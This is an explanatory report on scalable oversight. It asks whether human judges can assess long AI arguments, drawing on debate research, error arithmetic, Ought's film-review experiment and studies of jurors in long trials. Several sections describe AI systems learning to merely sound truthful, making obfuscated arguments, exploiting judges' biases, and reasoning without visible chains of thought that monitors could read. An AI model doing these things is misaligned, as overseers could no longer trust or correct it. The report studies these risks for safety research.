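# Can human judges evaluate AI arguments that depend on very long chains of reasoning?

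## Why does overseeing AI depend on people judging long arguments?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people could not check unaided. In several of its methods, an AI system gives an answer and an argument for it, and a human judge decides whether to accept the answer. These methods work only if the judge can tell sound arguments from unsound ones, including arguments that have hundreds of steps or depend on knowledge the judge lacks. Researchers have tested how people judge short AI arguments, but for very long ones they have to rely largely on evidence from other settings, such as complex trials and the checking of mathematical proofs.

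### Human approval as a training signal

Developers rely on human judgment because nobody knows how to write down rules for good behavior. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) assume that human values are too complex for simple rules. They describe the usual alternative, which is to ask people many questions about which answers or actions are better and train the system on their replies. This is commonly done through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those scores, then adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted scores. Some developers save money by letting AI systems do part of the rating, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that machine labels can be brittle or exploitable.

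A rater's approval is a good stand-in for truth only as far as the rater can tell true answers from false ones. Suppose a model writes two summaries of the evidence on a drug, one correct and full of qualifications, the other wrong but fluent. A rater with no medical training may well prefer the second, and training then pushes the model towards more answers like it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach models merely to sound truthful. The model need not intend to deceive. Irving and Askell observe that a system that learns from human judgments might have no notion of truth separate from the answers people rate best.

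How much oversight depends on judging long arguments varies by task. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a range of tasks in *AI safety via debate*. People can demonstrate some of them, such as picking up a block with a robot arm. They can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge the result. In harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice, so somebody has to point it out. That criticism may have a flaw of its own, which somebody else has to point out, and so on. Their proposal, debate, turns this series of criticisms into a game.

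### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Because one debater's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The debates are mainly for training. After training, a user can take a system's opening answer without running a debate.

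Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no further answer, Bali wins, and the judge has considered only one of dozens of possible objections. The judge can ignore the rest because a strong opponent would have raised a better objection if there were one. The judge can't rely on feeling certain to decide when the debate should stop, because each of the last three statements could have seemed decisive when it was made.

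Their example about prime numbers shows the narrowing more clearly. Suppose a debater claims to know how many primes there are below roughly a million. The judge can test one number but not a million, so the debater must also give the count for the lower half of the range. The judge gets the upper half's count by subtraction. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty splits, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract. Theorists have since worked out which kinds of question can be settled with so small a check.

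Debate relies on an assumption that Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, honesty is the best strategy, and systems that learn to win will learn to be honest. They present the claim as something to test in each setting. For a lie to lose, the honest debater has to find the false step, and the judge has to recognize that it is false once it is pointed out. The debater can fail, for instance, when the dishonest side makes an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side can locate. The judge can also fail, because people tend to assess arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Irving and colleagues wonder whether any reply would persuade a judge who believed the false opening statement from the start.

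Irving and Askell suspect, on intuition, that debate helps only judges who are above some threshold of ability. Those judges would reach correct answers well beyond what they could reach alone, because following an argument is easier than inventing one, but weaker judges would do worse with debate because the debaters would learn to appeal to their biases. They add that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

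### Consultancy and the two kinds of error

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a condition without an opponent, to test whether the opponent in a debate helps. A single adviser argues for one answer, and the experimenters assign the wrong answer half the time. The judge can question the adviser, but nobody else can contradict the adviser's claims. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person also faces one unreliable expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is also in a consultancy. However, a model in everyday use may be right far more than half the time.

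A judge can err by accepting a wrong conclusion (a false acceptance) or rejecting a right one (a false rejection). In a debate between two answers, one of them correct, a judge who picks the wrong answer makes both errors at once. In consultancy, a judge can make one error without the other. If half the answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything and a judge who rejects everything both score 50 percent, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one accepts wrong answers.

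For safety, false acceptance is usually worse than false rejection. Irving and colleagues write that honest ignorance is fine, while successful lies could be disastrous. False rejection still does damage in training, because it penalizes a model for a correct answer and rewards whatever the judge finds easier to believe. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also distinguishes two ways a person's checking can fail. The check may be too weak, so that a false claim passes even when the person follows it correctly, or the check may be adequate but the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Each additional step in an argument gives the person another chance to make such a mistake.

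### Three senses of "long", and technicality

An argument can be long simply in the number of words the judge has to read. Whether a 300-page contract contains a penalty for late delivery may depend on one sentence, and an adviser who quotes it spares the judge most of the reading. Michael and colleagues built their experiment around a similar gap in how much each side had read, and the design doesn't require a long chain of inference. Their debaters had read science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters, while the judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, in sessions of about 1,000 words.

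An argument can also be long in the number of steps its conclusion depends on, and "length" has this meaning from here on. A bank statement with a hundred transactions fits on a few pages, and anyone who can add can check each line, but the closing balance depends on all hundred. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can hold only three in mind at a time. In theory, such a judge could still reach the right verdict, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end. But they suspected that people judging under this limit would be weaker or more prone to error.

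The number of steps in an argument depends partly on who is judging it, because an argument that is short on the page can become very long when explained to a layperson. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. A specialist could perhaps confirm this in a minute, but the judge needs explanations of the definition, the theorem, the terms used in each, and the terms used to explain those terms.

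Technicality, meaning how much specialist knowledge it takes to judge a single step, is separate from length. Deciding whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumor takes one step and almost no reading, but most people cannot do it. A judge who lacks the specialist knowledge can sometimes rely on the form of the argument instead. In an example from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, Irving and colleagues list three statements that both debaters accept: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique. The debaters dispute a fourth statement, that the free functor is unique. A person with basic mathematics can see that it follows from the other three without knowing what a functor is. This works for concepts that people can handle mechanically, but Irving and colleagues concede that human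 reasoning routinely uses concepts that nobody can formalize, and reading an X-ray seems to be an example.

An argument's length can be traded off against how technical it is. Explaining a technical step splits it into more pieces, each of which takes less knowledge to follow. Irving and Askell list limited knowledge and limited computation among the reasons people give wrong answers. A question about medical malpractice may require detailed knowledge of medicine and law, and designing the best transit system may require more computation than any person can do. A method that eases one of these limits by adding to the other may not help the judge.

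### The argument and the process behind it

The argument an AI system gives a judge is not a record of how the system reached its answer. A mathematician, similarly, may guess a result and only later find the proof. The difference hardly matters for a proof or a sum, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how someone found it. But it matters a good deal when the question is about the system's own conduct, such as whether an agent carried out a task the way its user intended. For such questions, developers also look at the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended this monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehavior and that the opportunity for it may be fragile.

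The UK government's AI research body, AISI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes. The problems earlier models solved in the tests would take those students about six minutes at most. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

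The trend may well continue, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without writing to improvements in the underlying models. When less of a model's reasoning is visible, a judge has less to compare its argument with and must rely more on checking the argument itself, although the argument is no harder to check.

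### Why courts and mathematics are relevant

Irving and colleagues suggested looking at the law. In a trial, specialists explain technical matters to judges and juries who have no background in them, the opposing side can object, and some trials last for months. Long mathematical proofs are another comparison. The people who check them usually know the field, so technicality troubles them less and the effect of length is easier to see. Mathematicians also generally want their proofs to be right. If specialists still miss errors in these proofs, a lay judge facing a dishonest debater is unlikely to do better without help.

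The comparison has a serious weakness because nobody trains human experts against the judge. A witness may be a skilled persuader, but experts in most fields may have practice only in trying to tell the truth. Training repeatedly adjusts a debating model towards whatever wins verdicts. Irving and Askell write that once the judge is fixed, the debaters will learn either to help that judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for AI systems exploiting people's prior beliefs and biases. This can happen without a false statement, because the framing of truthful evidence can also steer the person who assesses it, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues.

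Court results are not necessarily too optimistic, because training improves the honest debater as well, and the rules differ in ways that may favor the truth. Lawyers must argue for their client, whereas debaters in the 2018 proposal choose their answers and may agree. These debaters can also win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments without addressing the rest. Trials are therefore better evidence about what lay people can follow than about who would win a debate between trained systems.

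In 2019, Irving and Askell called on social scientists to help gather direct evidence. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so they proposed using people as both the debaters and the judge, and testing whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. The experimenters would need to know the true answer, the false answer would need to be plausible, and the debaters would need to know more than the judge. The complete argument would also need to be too long to fit into the debate. Otherwise one side could write out a full proof, and the experimenters would learn little about judging an argument from only part of it.

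They had already tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science. The question in the first was whether two classes of computational problems are probably equal. Even the layperson who was present throughout picked the lying debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In the second debate, they let a judge ask questions along the way.

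## How does accuracy change when an argument is judged step by step?

A long argument may be easier to judge one step at a time, because each step takes less reading and memory than the whole. But the verdict then depends on many separate judgments, and mistakes in them add up. These mistakes matter most in a conjunctive argument, which fails if any step is false. The natural rule is to accept such an argument only if every step passes, but then a judge who wrongly rejects one step will reject the whole argument, even if its conclusion is correct.

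### How small errors add up

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a sound step 1 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The judge then accepts every step of a correct 100-step argument with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For 1,000 steps, the probability is about 0.004 percent. The table gives this probability for other lengths and error rates.

| Steps | 0.1% error per step | 1% error per step | 10% error per step |
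|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |

When an argument is wrong, the judge may never read the false step. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to read 50 chosen at random. If the judge recognizes a false step 80 percent of the time, the chance of catching this one is 5 percent times 80 percent, or 4 percent. If ten steps were false, the same judge would have about a one in three chance of catching at least one. Reading every step raises the chance of catching a single false step to 80 percent, but it also gives the judge about a thousand chances to reject a sound step by mistake.

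According to *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which the check passes right answers, divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. For the judge who reads every step, this ratio is about 5 whether the argument has 10 steps or 1,000, because extra sound steps lower both rates by the same factor. Acceptance therefore remains decent evidence at any length, but it almost never happens when the argument is very long. Rejection becomes weak evidence of an error as arguments get longer. At 100 steps, the judge rejects 63 percent of correct arguments and 93 percent of those with one false step, and at 1,000 steps nearly all of both. For the judge who reads only 50 of 1,000 steps, the ratio is about 1.04, so acceptance is almost no evidence that the argument is right.

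These figures assume that mistakes are independent. Without that assumption, Aksu shows only that a correct 100-step argument passes between 0 and 99 percent of the time when the error rate is 1 percent per step. The pass rate would reach 99 percent only if all the mistakes fell on the same few arguments, for instance because the judge is occasionally too tired to follow anything. Real judges also differ in skill, and the careful ones would raise the average above 37 percent.

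Hume raised this worry in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that the rules of mathematics are certain, but people can make mistakes in applying them, so their results are only probable. How far to trust an accountant's total, for example, depends on the accountant's experience and the length of the account. Hume also observed that mathematicians grow more confident in a proof each time they go through it, and more confident still when colleagues approve it. Merchants, he noted, structure their accounts to give some protection against error, presumably by something like double-entry bookkeeping.

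Hume then argued that any estimate of one's own reliability may also be mistaken, as may the estimate of that estimate, and that these repeated doubts would eventually leave no belief at all. He didn't think anyone could really reason this way, because the mind stops responding to such strained arguments. For the same reason, he thought, a subtle argument convinces people less the more effort it takes to follow, even when they understand it perfectly. If he was right, people may reject some long arguments without finding anything wrong with them.

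### Several judges for each step

One of Hume's remedies is to ask more people. If five judges each err 10 percent of the time, independently, their majority errs about 0.9 percent of the time. One such judge would pass a correct 100-step argument less than once in 30,000 attempts, while five judges voting on each step would pass it 42 percent of the time. Eleven judges per step would raise this to 97 percent, but would require 1,100 judgments. The number of judges needed per step grows only slowly with the argument's length, so voting could in principle work even for very long arguments.

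By Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, if voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (Dietrich and Spiekermann, *Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If each voter is right less than 50 percent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. This matters in debate because a dishonest debater can put the false step where most people go wrong. Judges who are right 90 percent of the time on average may be right far less often on that step.

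In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), AI models solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. The system sampled at least three responses for each move and chose between them by vote. A few moves needed noticeably more rounds of voting than the rest. However, the puzzle has fixed rules, and no person judged any of the moves.

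Voting helps much less when judges tend to make the same mistakes. This can happen even if the judges have never talked to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that shared evidence or concepts can mislead several people at once. If 2 percent of sound steps look wrong to everybody, a correct 100-step argument will be accepted at most about 13 percent of the time, however many judges vote.

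*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that, because of such shared errors, a panel of nine AI judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The 2.2 estimate is the number of judges, n, divided by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.39, so a panel of such judges would be worth at most about 2.6 votes, whatever its size.

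Choosing a diverse set of AI judges may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In a model of such correlations from *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), if each agent is right 80 percent of the time, a majority vote among an unlimited number of agents would still make 21 to 90 percent as many errors as one agent. These results are all for machines. People with different training might share fewer errors, but lay judges reading the same explanation from the same debater might share many.

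### Independent lines of support

Some arguments can still hold when one step is false. If two separate calculations give the same total, the total can be right even if one of them contains a mistake. At an error rate of 0.1 percent per step, the formula in Viteri and DeDeo's *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020) gives an 18 percent chance that a chain of 200 steps fails. With two independent lines of 100 steps each, the chance that both fail is only 0.9 percent.

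Viteri and DeDeo's paper is partly a reply to Hume. At an error rate of 0.1 percent per step, a chain of more than about 700 steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake, yet mathematicians are confident of much longer proofs. Viteri and DeDeo suggest that a proof works more like a network than a chain, because later claims depend on the same earlier ones by different routes. In their model, a claim gains credibility both from the claims that support it and from the plausible results that follow from it. As a network grows, each route gets weaker, but the number of routes can grow fast enough to compensate. Past a certain point, confidence in the modeled proof jumps from doubt to near certainty.

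They ran the model on 48 proofs written in Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs, and on four texts by human authors, including Euclid's geometry and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, belief in the final theorem ended above 99 percent for most of the Coq proofs. It reached about 94 percent for Wiles's proof, where the text leaves out many links between claims. Neither a simple chain nor a tree with a limited number of branches at each point can produce the jump in belief.

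This reply to Hume explains why mathematicians feel sure, but not whether they should. Viteri and DeDeo say that a proof with a logical error could win belief in the same explosive way, and they had no collection of invalid proofs on which to test this. In their model, when confidence in the conclusion gets too strong relative to confidence in the steps, doubts about the conclusion spread down through the whole proof, even if the premises are excellent. Redundancy helps a judge choosing between two debaters only if the judge can tell that the lines of argument are independent, because two that look separate may rest on the same false premise.

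### When many small checks beat one large one

A judge who can't examine every step has to decide how many checks are enough. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work out this number for a person who questions an AI system about a claim. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough checks have passed. In their running example, an organizer checks an AI-written conference schedule one requirement at a time, and one requirement is that no speaker has two overlapping sessions.

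The calculation uses two numbers for each check: q, an upper limit on how often a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly, and c, a lower limit on how often the person carries it out correctly. Even if every incorrectly performed check lets the claim through, a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). With q at 0.20 and c at 0.985, that is 21 percent for one check and about 4.5 percent for two. The person multiplies the values of 1 − c(1 − q) together as checks pass and accepts the claim once the product falls below a risk chosen in advance. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit on the risk holds however the AI system adapts its answers.

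A true claim must also pass every check. In each round, the AI system must give an adequate answer and the person must check it correctly, so the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim shrinks as the review gets longer. In one of the paper's examples, the person will tolerate up to 10 percent false acceptance and 20 percent false rejection, and c starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 with each check. Two to eleven checks meet both limits. With one check, false acceptance could exceed 10 percent, and with twelve, false rejection could exceed 20 percent.

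Splitting a review into small checks helps only if each check becomes much easier. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of verifying the product of two 20-by-20 matrices. One is to multiply them again, which would expose any error if done perfectly. The other is a shortcut that tests the claimed product on a random column of zeros and ones, which a wrong product passes at most half the time. They assume that a person does the full multiplication correctly 93.8 percent of the time, so false acceptance could be as high as 6.2 percent, above the target of 5 percent. Five shortcut tests lower false acceptance to 3.3 percent and still accept a correct product at least 91 percent of the time. However, this advantage depends on how demanding the full multiplication is. If they halve its assumed mental load, it also meets the targets for both rejecting wrong products and accepting correct ones.

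Random checking works much less well for the conference schedule. With 100 requirements, a conflict may violate only one of them, so a random check may have only a 1 percent chance of finding it. If the organizer carries out 90 percent of checks correctly and accepts a 5 percent chance of approving a flawed schedule, the rule requires 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes them all is close to zero. The matrix test does better because an error anywhere in the product shows up in at least half of the possible tests. Some debate protocols have the opponent choose which step to check instead of choosing one at random.

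Nobody has yet measured c for people reviewing AI arguments, so the values in these examples are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues note that an average success rate from an experiment would not be enough, because the limit has to hold even when an AI system gives accurate answers in a form that makes mistakes more likely. Their simulations used a second AI model as the checker instead of a person, and it did not follow the prescribed rule. In one pairing, on very hard exam questions, it accepted 32 percent of the wrong initial answers and only 25 percent of the right ones.

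### Ought's experiment with film reviews

The most direct evidence on how people judge isolated steps comes from an experiment by Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to divide reasoning among people who each see only a small part of a problem. Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues describe it in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. In either case, the expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

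Each argument formed a tree and came in three versions. At depth 0, the judge saw only the main claim. At depth 1, quotations supported the claim directly. At depth 2, quotations supported smaller claims, which in turn supported the main one. Judges did not see the review or the other steps. Some rated how likely a smaller claim was, given its quotations, and others rated how likely the main claim was if all the smaller ones were true. At least four people judged each step, and the whole tree passed only if every step did. Ought built 51 trees, and its main analysis used the 49 that had enough judgments. These averaged 4.2 steps at depth 2 and received 2,722 judgments across the three versions.

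| Depth | Mean steps | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The arguments helped, since judges who saw only the main claim performed at chance. But the accuracy figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose two settings after seeing the data: how to combine the judges' ratings of a step, and how high the combined rating had to be for the step to pass. They chose these separately for each depth to keep false acceptances low. Two other pairs of settings gave accuracies of 0.59 and 0.55 at depth 2. The gap between depths 1 and 2 is about two trees, and the researchers say that their results don't show a significant difference. Depth-2 judges also had somewhat more text to use when they assessed the main claim.

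With the chosen settings, the judges accepted only one of the 25 false claims at depth 2, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The arithmetic predicts this pattern for a strict rule, although here it appears after only about four steps. The best setting for depth 2 relied on nearly the lowest rating each step received, so a single skeptical judge could often cause a whole tree to be rejected. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and average ratings were mostly above 50 percent even for claims the experts had written to be false.

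To see why the judges went wrong, Ought examined the trees under a more lenient setting, which produced nine false acceptances and twelve false rejections. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges didn't notice that some necessary evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims established that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading, but not that the politics were the reason for the excitement. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

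Judges accepted other false claims because the evidence against them was spread across the review, and splitting the argument removed that context. Two quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to show they were in high school. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did. Similarly, in six of the twelve cases where judges rejected a true claim, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, as when a critic conveys a film's quality over a whole paragraph without stating it. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve, so the judges were not always wrong to reject a step.

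Ought lists many flaws in its own experiment. The same employees wrote the claims and the trees, they knew the purpose of the experiment, and they picked claims that suited trees of depth 2. The judges' instructions changed slightly during the experiment, and many participants judged more than one step of the same tree, although the researchers tried to exclude anyone who had already seen too much. The texts were also short and required no specialist knowledge.

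### Later experiments

Later studies have mostly shown people a whole chain of reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 online workers an AI model's moral judgment about an image and a short scenario, along with the model's reasoning, and planted an error in some of the chains. Workers reported an error in 69 percent of the chains with a contradiction and 66 percent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39 percent of those with a missing premise. They also reported errors in 15.5 percent of the sound chains. Missing premises were the hardest errors to spot, as in Ought's experiment, even though these workers could see the whole argument.

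By Aksu's rule, a worker's report of no error in one of these chains raises the odds that it is sound, rather than missing a premise, by a factor of only about 1.4. A confident tone made workers less likely to report an error, and workers who agreed with the model's verdict also tended to report fewer errors. People might do better at checking facts or sums, since moral questions invite readers to go by their own opinion. The task also asked for a quick yes or no and did not require a line-by-line review.

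Dividing an argument into labeled parts may not help people find errors either. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants AI-written solutions in six formats. The solutions averaged about four steps, and some contained a planted error. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into subproblems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step solutions. With the preferred formats, they also reported errors in correct solutions more often. Participants saw all the parts together, so these results are better evidence about how to lay out an argument than about judging a step in isolation.

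No published experiment appears to have tried Ought's method on much deeper trees, although its researchers expected depth 5 to work for a larger set of claims. If each claim kept branching as it did at depth 2, a depth-5 tree would have about 150 steps. Judges at depth 2 accepted 42 percent of the true claims, which means they passed each step about 81 percent of the time if their decisions were independent. At that rate, they would accept even a 20-step tree for a true claim less than 2 percent of the time. To accept about 86 percent of correct trees at depth 5, they would have to reject no more than one sound step in a thousand.

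## How well do jurors follow long and complex trials?

Jurors in a long trial have a much harder task than the people who judged Ought's film-review arguments one step at a time. They listen to two opposing sides for weeks or months and then reach a verdict on everything they have heard. This is probably the closest existing equivalent of a very long debate before lay judges. Usually nobody knows the right verdict, even afterwards, so researchers have mostly had to measure substitutes for accuracy, such as how difficult jurors found the evidence and whether the trial judge would have reached the same verdict.

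### Can a case be too complex for a jury?

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in civil suits over more than twenty dollars. Few other countries use civil juries much. According to Greene's *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2009), trial judges in England and New Zealand can decide especially complex or technical questions themselves. American trial judges had no clear authority to do so. But the Supreme Court suggested in a footnote to *Ross v. Bernhard* (1970) that the right to a jury could depend on "the practical abilities and limitations of juries".

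Federal appeals courts then disagreed about whether this created an exception for complex cases. Cecil, Lind and Bermant (1987) describe the two main cases in *Jury Service in Lengthy Civil Trials*, a study for the federal courts' research agency. One combined 18 securities lawsuits against more than 100 defendants. The trial court expected at least 240 witnesses, 24,000 documents and a two-year trial, and refused to use a jury. In 1979 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, reversed that decision and rejected any exception for complexity.

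The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and some neighboring states, took the opposite view in *Japanese Electronic Products* (1980). The plaintiffs alleged that 24 main defendants and almost 100 others had conspired over prices. A jury would have had to assess about ten years of an industry's conduct around the world. The court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, can override the right to a jury when a case is too complex for a jury to decide rationally, with a reasonable understanding of the evidence and the law.

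The disagreement was partly about what jurors can do, and the Ninth Circuit remarked that there had been little research on this. The courts mostly had anecdotes, and these conflicted. In 1978, the jury in a five-month antitrust trial involving IBM deadlocked after 19 days of deliberation. The foreman told the trial judge that a qualified juror would have to be "a computer technician, a lawyer, an economist". Another juror thought they had come very close to a verdict and that a jury could definitely decide such a case.

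### Trials of a few days and trials of a month or more

To go beyond anecdotes, Cecil and colleagues compared jurors from 29 federal civil trials that had lasted at least 20 days with jurors from 31 that had lasted one to six days. They matched the two groups of trials as closely as possible by district, judge and type of case. In 1981, interviewers telephoned 99 jurors from the long trials and 81 from the short ones. The last two rows of the table cover only the 123 jurors who took part in deliberations.

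| What jurors reported | Long trials | Short trials |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence was difficult or very difficult | 46% | 29% |
| Attention wandered at least occasionally | 46% | 24% |
| Trial judge's final instructions were difficult or very difficult | 30% | 8% |
| Understanding how to reach a verdict was difficult or very difficult | 49% | 24% |

Jurors in the long trials reported more difficulty on every question, but most of them still called the evidence easy or very easy. The increase is modest given that the long trials lasted at least three times as long as the short ones, and usually much longer. The proportion who struggled with the instructions rose more steeply, though this may be because long trials involve more complicated law. When Cecil and colleagues asked for examples of difficult evidence, 62 percent of the jurors who gave one mentioned something scientific or technical.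 Such examples were about as common in short trials as in long ones, once the researchers allowed for the larger number of long-trial jurors who found the evidence difficult.

The long and short trials were too loosely matched to isolate the effect of length. Thirteen of the 29 long trials were antitrust cases, compared with one of the 31 short ones, and antitrust cases tend to involve economics that most jurors have never studied. Cecil and colleagues could not tell whether the amount of evidence or its nature caused the extra difficulty. The interviews also took place years after many of the trials, when jurors may have forgotten how confused they had been.

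A British survey had far more jurors, with more than 8,000 replying from over 800 trials. For two weeks in February 1992, court clerks in almost every Crown Court in England and Wales, where juries try serious crimes, handed out questionnaires in every case that finished. Zander (2026), who led the survey, revisits its jury results in *What the Crown Court Study tells...*. In trials that lasted one day, 5 percent of jurors had found it difficult to remember the evidence, compared with 27 percent in trials that lasted over a week. Only about a fifth of the jurors had sat for more than three days, so the survey provides little evidence about trials that last for months.

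### Two British fraud cases

Long fraud trials have caused most of the argument about juries in Britain. In 1996 a jury acquitted Kevin and Ian Maxwell, sons of the publisher Robert Maxwell, of fraud over company pension funds. According to *Members of the jury* (Honess and Charman, 2002), acquittals like these added to doubts about whether lay people could assess the evidence in such cases. In 1998 the British government invited comments on replacing the jury in serious fraud cases. In 2026 New Law Journal reported on renewed proposals to remove juries from complex fraud trials entirely.

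Honess, Levi and Charman tested doubts about jurors' competence by simulating the Maxwell trial. Participants had to decide, among other tasks, whether Kevin Maxwell was guilty. In *Juror competence in serious frauds since Roskill* (2003), they assessed how well people understood the evidence, how they reasoned about each side's case, and how far they relied on ideas from outside the trial. They had earlier concluded in *Juror competence in processing complex information* (1998) that non-specialists can understand such evidence and are competent to reach a verdict, provided there is "some screening and focused assistance". This leaves open how an unscreened jury would manage without help. The simulation also examined individual jurors, not the decisions of a whole jury.

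Researchers had a chance to question real jurors after the Jubilee Line case, which concerned alleged corruption in contracts to extend a London Underground line. The trial collapsed in March 2005 (HMCPSI, 2006), after 22 months. English law normally bars researchers from asking jurors how they reached a verdict, but this jury never began its deliberations.

*Report on Interviews with Jurors in the Jubilee Line Case* (Lloyd-Bostock, 2005) describes interviews with 11 of the 12 original jurors about five months after the trial. Eight of them also met as a group to discuss the evidence. They had no notes or documents with them, and they had not heard all of the evidence or the judge's summing-up. Even so, they recalled the charges, many of the witnesses and the substance of their testimony. Most jurors complained more about tedium and repetition than about difficulty. One said the evidence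 was not hard to understand but its sheer volume was a burden.

The task grew more complicated as the trial went on. After about six months, one juror began to consult her old notes much more because later witnesses were contradicting earlier ones. The defense listed 46 files of documents. Jurors could look things up in court but had little time to do so while witnesses were speaking, and they could not take their notes into the jury room. A person judging an AI debate could search the whole transcript, so memory may limit them less than it limits jurors.

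Lloyd-Bostock concluded that the jurors had a good understanding of the case as the lawyers had presented it, but cautioned that jurors who say they understand may not. These jurors had a reason to insist that they had understood, because newspapers had portrayed them as unable to follow the evidence. Robins's *Mind the two year gap* quotes one of them as saying, "We understood every single thing." The chief inspector agreed that they had a good grasp of the evidence but, according to LCCSA's *In the Media*, he accepted in his report that other cases might be too complex to manage under existing arrangements.

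The jurors found the defense much less clear than the prosecution, and often could not see the point of its questions. If one side of a debate is harder to follow, a judge may take this as a sign that it is wrong, even though its case may simply need more explanation. So a long, correct argument could lose to a short, incorrect one.

### More evidence, harder language and harder law

Heuer and Penrod (1994), in *Trial Complexity*, studied 75 civil and 85 criminal trials in American courts. From the trial judges' questionnaires, they identified three separate dimensions of complexity: the complexity of the evidence, the complexity of the law, and the quantity of information. Each affected jurors' own assessments of the trial in a different way, but none was significantly related to whether the jury and the trial judge agreed on the verdict.

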